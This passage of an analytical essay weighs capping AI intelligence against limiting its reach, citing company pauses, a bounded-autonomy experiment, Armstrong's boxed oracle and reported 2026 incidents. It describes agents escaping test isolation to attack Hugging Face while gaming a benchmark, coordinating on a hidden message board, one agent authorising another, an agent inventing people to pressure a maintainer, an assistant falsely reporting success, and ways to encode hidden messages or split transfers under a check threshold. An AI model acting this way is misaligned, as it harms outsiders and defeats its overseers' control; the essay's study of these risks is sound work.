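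Even so, both leading companies paused some of their work later that year. After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic has restarted most of the training. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Altman and Brockman say in OpenAI's 30 November post that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but give no figure.

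Anthropic announced a longer delay on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. This time it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers this substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

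The cost is probably lower than that. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic's smaller research projects continue, although it has postponed the general release of some advanced models. It has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with their progress by January.

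After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's extra speed. If the new model made their work 20% faster, two weeks with the old one would set them back a little over two days. Amodei wants a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. By the same calculation, a 90-day wait would set research back 15 days for each new model, and more if each model gave a larger speedup.

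### Why a lone cap costs the most

If only one company caps its systems, it loses the work those systems could have done and also loses customers to its rivals. The invented figures below show yearly profits for two companies that start out equal.

| Choice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither caps its systems | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Only A caps its systems | $6 billion | $14 billion |
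| Both cap their systems | $9 billion | $9 billion |

If B has no cap, A loses $4 billion by adopting one. If B has a cap, A could earn $14 billion without one and $9 billion with one. A therefore makes more money without a cap whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both stay uncapped, even if both would give up $1 billion for a safer industry. If only A adopts a cap, it makes the smallest profit, and people are hardly any safer because B's uncapped system still exists.

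A rule that applied to both companies would reduce the cost to $1 billion each, which is what customers would have paid for the extra intelligence. Altman and Brockman want shared standards for this reason. Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable.

A leading company has more reason to support a limit on the pace of progress than a fixed ceiling, because a ceiling lets its competitors catch up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a follower. If everyone accepts a ceiling at the leader's current level for six months, the follower catches up after three. If a rule instead halves everyone's speed for six months, the leader is still ahead at the end.

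A common rule also has to cover enough of the companies that could build a stronger system. Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept going, the American lead could disappear within a year. But copying methods that have already worked only helps a follower until it catches up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks China is further than Amodei believes from being able to advance the frontier.

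### Opposition to any slowdown

Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wants development to slow during what he considers its most dangerous stage.

Mowshowitz objects that these reasons against a pause have different implications. If the problem is that China would continue, a pause that included China would be acceptable, but if the problem is the lost benefits, even a worldwide pause would be a mistake. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The distinction matters for a cap too, because an international agreement could remove the competitive disadvantage but not the loss of benefits. Mowshowitz also says Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic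 can build AI safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

Governments have objected mainly on competitive grounds. According to Alberto, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown by arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump's objection would be much weaker if China accepted the same limit, and China's objection would be much weaker if it helped write the rule. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, though it wouldn't limit anyone's models.

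Others think the danger is too easy to correct to justify a cap. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, called it an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its makers regretted, and if one did, they would change its algorithms. Developers have repeatedly retrained or restricted models after incidents, as he expected. But his claim about regret hasn't held up, because the people who built the agents that broke into Hugging Face regretted the break-in and could make corrections only afterward.

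### The cost of limiting reach

Limiting a system's reach also has drawbacks. Bostrom notes that physical containment makes a system less useful, which some sponsors and developers may refuse to accept. He also expects developers to lose patience with tripwires that keep interrupting their work. But a well-designed limit on reach can sometimes make a system better at its job.

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested this with an assistant inside a business program that stores records of clients, tasks and invoices. A user types a request, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decides which actions to take. In the restricted version, the model could see only the actions the user had permission to perform. The software also checked each request for missing information before acting on it and asked the user to confirm sensitive multi-step jobs. The unrestricted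 version had none of these three protections. Both versions kept the business program's own security checks.

Both versions received the same 25 tasks. The figures for a person doing the work by hand came from industry benchmarks.

| Measure | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Harmful changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed a person after the first request | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
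| Average time per routine action | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

In one task, a user asked the assistant to update John's phone number, but three clients were called John. The restricted version listed all three and asked which one the user meant. The unrestricted version picked one, changed the wrong record and reported success. The program's security checks couldn't catch the error, because the user was allowed to edit that client and the request was in the right form.

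In another task, a user asked the assistant to create a client but gave only a name. The restricted version returned an error listing the email address and phone number as missing, and the model asked for them. The unrestricted version returned a general error, so the model guessed the missing details and succeeded on its third attempt. Clearer error messages account for some of the restricted version's advantage, and a designer could provide them without restricting anything.

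The six extra completed tasks came from three of the test's seven kinds of task. Three involved ambiguous names, two involved several steps, and one was routine. Sohail and Haider chose most of the tasks to provoke the failures their protections were designed to prevent, so ordinary office work would probably show a smaller difference. They also built the system they tested, used it in a single application, and ran each task once per version. If the restrictions made no difference to success, a gap of six tasks or more would still appear by chance about 7% of the time. The difference between two harmful changes and none could easily be due to chance.

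Sohail and Haider's strongest evidence doesn't depend on those numbers. Code removes forbidden actions from the list before the model sees it, so the model can't choose them through that route, whatever its goal. They deliberately used a cheap, weak model to show that the protection comes from the software around it. But this doesn't show how well the restrictions would hold against a much more intelligent model trying to get around them.

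The main drawback of the restrictions in the test was the time they took from people. They added about 1.5 seconds to each routine action, but almost a third of the tasks needed someone to approve a plan or answer a question. If each interruption took 30 seconds, that would add about ten seconds to the average task, or nearly three hours over a thousand tasks. Doing the work by hand would take much longer, at 81 seconds for a routine action in the benchmarks. The interruptions would be a bigger problem for a company that wanted its agents to work all night with nobody awake to answer, and a probe near Jupiter would wait far longer than 30 seconds for an answer.

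Limiting a system's reach hinders its work least when the value of that work lies in ideas. When Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits, it only had to send designs to an evaluator and read the scores. The task required great intelligence and almost no reach, so a strict limit on its actions would not have affected the result, whereas a cap on its intelligence might have prevented it. A strict limit on actions would seriously hinder a system that defends a computer network, because it has to act before an attacker does.

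Limits on an agent's reach are also easier for a company to adopt alone. Capping a model's intelligence makes the product weaker, but restricting an agent's actions may make it more attractive, since Bengio and colleagues name worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting agents. A business that fears an agent will edit the wrong client's records has a reason to pay for a slower, more restricted one.

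## Do limits on reach hold against a capable system?

The case for limiting a system's reach rather than its intelligence depends on the limits holding even when the system is cleverer than the people who set them. Advocates of capping intelligence doubt that they will.

### An AI that only answers questions

Researchers first argued about this using a hypothetical AI called an oracle, which only answers questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) described an oracle that sits in a sealed box, controls no machinery, and exchanges only text messages with its keepers. He concluded that it would still be dangerous because it could manipulate them. It could offer them a world without poverty or disease, exploit rivalries between them, or design a useful machine with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy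 that nobody dared to switch it off. A more intelligent oracle would do all of this better, so the same box gives less protection as the system inside it improves.

There was little evidence at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had played the part of a boxed AI against volunteers who would each receive $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded three of the five to let him out. With so few games, his true success rate could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the volunteers had little to lose by giving in.

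*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't show that AI could talk its way out of a laboratory, because a guard who expects manipulation is harder to persuade than a possible donor. But it weakens one argument for capping intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought a machine of at most human intelligence would lack superhuman powers of persuasion, yet these systems out-persuaded experts without being more intelligent than people at everything.

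Armstrong still thought the box worth having, because it leaves persuasion as the only way out. The box is also easier to defend if the oracle can say very little. If the oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", three answers have 27 possible combinations, just enough to encode one letter, so a hidden message of 200 letters would take 600 answers. If it may give a probability to three figures, each answer can encode two letters, and the same message would take 100 answers. The oracle could still mislead people through the answers themselves, for example by steering them towards one line of research.

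Armstrong suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers after it gives them. He also suggests resetting the oracle after each run, so that it can't carry out a long plan, and putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate, since they would be unlikely to tell the same lie. The last two precautions depend on keeping runs separate, which has proved difficult. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that agents in its training runs and tests, many of which should have been working alone, left notes for one another and began to pool their work.

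Armstrong thought that people probably already knew how to confine an AI physically and that research on its motives would achieve more. Bostrom classed confinement as a capability control. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Bostrom when he writes that such controls are generally thought to be temporary at best.

### The breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that AI agents had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and AISI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

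| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July, with the main attack from 10 July | April onwards | 25 to 28 July |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | Three incidents, each with a different model | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Harm | Hugging Face lost limited private data and some credentials; agents used four accounts on other services | Unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | None found |
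| Limit on internet access | In place, but the agents overcame it | Missing because of a configuration error | None, on purpose |

Only OpenAI's case tests whether a limit holds. OpenAI (2026) first described its test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, though they could install software through a company service. They escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in another company's software.

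The agents were trying to cheat on a very hard test. Of its 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the attack were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly concluded that the test would also check how they got those answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. This fits the broad definition of will, since the agents had no grudge against Hugging Face but gave too little weight to harming it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was clearly unethical.

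Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The company said it had found no tampering with its public models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI took the main model out of use, delayed training runs and built more isolated test environments. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests.

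Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased model. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, so they did not check OpenAI's claim that the agents overcame a properly tested barrier.

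In Anthropic's case, people failed to set a limit. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the company blamed a "configuration error" that had given the models access to the open internet. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models mistook the real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the three organisations four days later.

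How long the breaches went unnoticed is more worrying than the error. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, about three months after the first breach. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, so the three incidents amount to about one in 47,000 runs. The rate among runs with an open connection could be much higher.

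AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. AISI stresses in its *Incident Report* that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's other systems. In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

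Agents took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI attributes the unsanctioned actions to the difficulty of the task, a mistake in some runs that led agents to conclude that there was no permitted solution, and the lack of any instruction not to deceive real people. In other runs the agents had everything they needed and still went beyond the task.

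AISI's staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance because there was no technical barrier. In this case the safeguard that worked was the person an AI tried to persuade, the reverse of what Armstrong expected. But the maintainer was only one person, and the agent had considered coming back with a new identity.

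### Why a connected agent differs from a probe

Distance and fuel limit a space probe no matter how intelligent its program is, but an agent on a network can act on a computer in another country as easily as on one nearby. It gains the abilities of each machine it gets into, so its reach can grow while it works.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* traces the concern to a combination of work across many fields, fast communication, the use of outside tools, long sequences of action and wide deployment. It gives the example of institutions that may fail at the same time because they rely on the same models or infrastructure. Two rovers on Mars couldn't fail together in this way through, for instance, a shared password.

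People also have much less time to step in. Hugging Face's log of the attack holds more than 17,000 events, or about one every ten seconds if they were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. At one action every ten seconds, agents would take about 180 more in that time.

Limits on reach hold better when defenders have capable AI systems too. Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of language models and used others to reconstruct it in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to read the attackers' commands because their safety filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model it could run itself.

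### Physical gates for digital actions

Engineers can limit a software agent's reach in some of the ways that distance limits a probe's by adding obstacles of the kind Luuk recommends, such as a physical key, a second person's approval or a fixed delay. Armstrong had made a similar point about simple barriers, suggesting that an oracle might conceivably defeat an advanced electronic lock but couldn't kick down a wall without limbs.

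A gate works best when the action is rare, can wait, and has to pass through a single place. The table applies these conditions to some ordinary cases.

| Action | Possible gate | What the gate misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a dam's floodgates | A key at the dam and two operators | Time, if a flood comes quickly |
| Making a very large bank transfer | A phone call to the customer and a day's delay | Many small transfers |
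| Updating software on millions of devices | Two engineers with a key they keep offline | Urgent repairs have to wait |
| Erasing a company's records | A backup on a disconnected drive | Theft of the originals |
| Connecting a test machine to the internet | A person plugs in a cable | The test can't download anything |
| Reading files, writing to people, calculating | None that leaves the system useful | Persuasion, planning and theft of information |

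The bank transfer shows why people can't check every action. Suppose a bank handles ten million payments a day and one employee, taking a minute for each, can check 480. Checking them all would take more than 20,000 people. If the bank checks only payments over $100,000, and those are one in 10,000, three people can do it. But a system with access to enough accounts could then make 1,000 payments of $99,000 and take $99 million. The bank could also limit the daily total, but that would delay some honest customers' payments.

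Luuk accepts that his methods can't stop an agent that gets round the gates before anyone responds and can act the moment it has control. He gives two examples of this: financial transfers at machine speed, and changes to cloud computers by anyone who holds the right credentials. A person could check either one first, but customers pay for both because they are fast. Gates also can't undo a leak, because nobody can recall information once someone has copied it.

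People at a gate also have to know whose approval they are relying on. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because its next step looked unauthorised. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A second approval adds very little if it can come from another AI or through any channel an AI can write to. Luuk therefore recommends independent identity checks. He also warns that an agent that can attempt persuasion many times will get through a weak arrangement sooner.

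### Poor engineering, or flaws nobody can rule out

People who favour limits on reach can reply that the 2026 cases show only careless work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet in late May. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected service and restarted the tests before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing.

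OpenAI also wasn't using all the protections it had. Its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests, and it says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from its public product. These figures come from OpenAI, which improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the monitors may look more effective here than they would in a new incident.

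Every organisation, including Anthropic with its configuration error and AISI with its open connection, had an obvious mistake to correct. We also hear mainly about the barriers that fail, because nobody publishes a report when an agent is blocked and gives up.

Critics can reply that OpenAI had tested its barrier and thought it sound. Testing can't show that no flaws are left. Yampolskiy goes further, arguing that nobody has shown, even in principle, that people can control a highly capable AI. He thinks they can make it safer but never completely safe, and that partial safety isn't enough when humanity itself could be lost.

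His standard suits the self-improving superintelligence he analysed, but it is too strict for a hospital's scheduling agent. Nobody has proved that bank vaults are free of flaws either, and banks manage the risk with alarms, guards and insurance. The comparison fails if a single break-in could do irreparable harm, or if thieves improve much faster than vaults.

Many copies of a system trying independently can get past a barrier that would probably stop one, and if they can communicate, a single success may make the barrier useless against all of them. On OpenAI's unauthorised message board, for example, any agent that had found a way past a barrier could tell the others.

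Engineers usually combine several barriers when they can't rely on one. If three barriers fail independently, each once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. Barriers that run on the same network or depend on the same supplier's software don't fail independently, and an intelligent system can look for whatever they share. OpenAI has since added network controls so that one compromised program or service can't open a path to the internet on its own.

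Engineers can check simple barriers most thoroughly. Yampolskiy himself says people can completely verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its code. An unplugged network cable has no code to check, and it blocks a highly capable program as well as a weak one. For its tests, OpenAI could have loaded the software the agents needed beforehand and then disconnected the machines. But companies buy office agents to send email, update records and place orders, which the agents can't do without a network.
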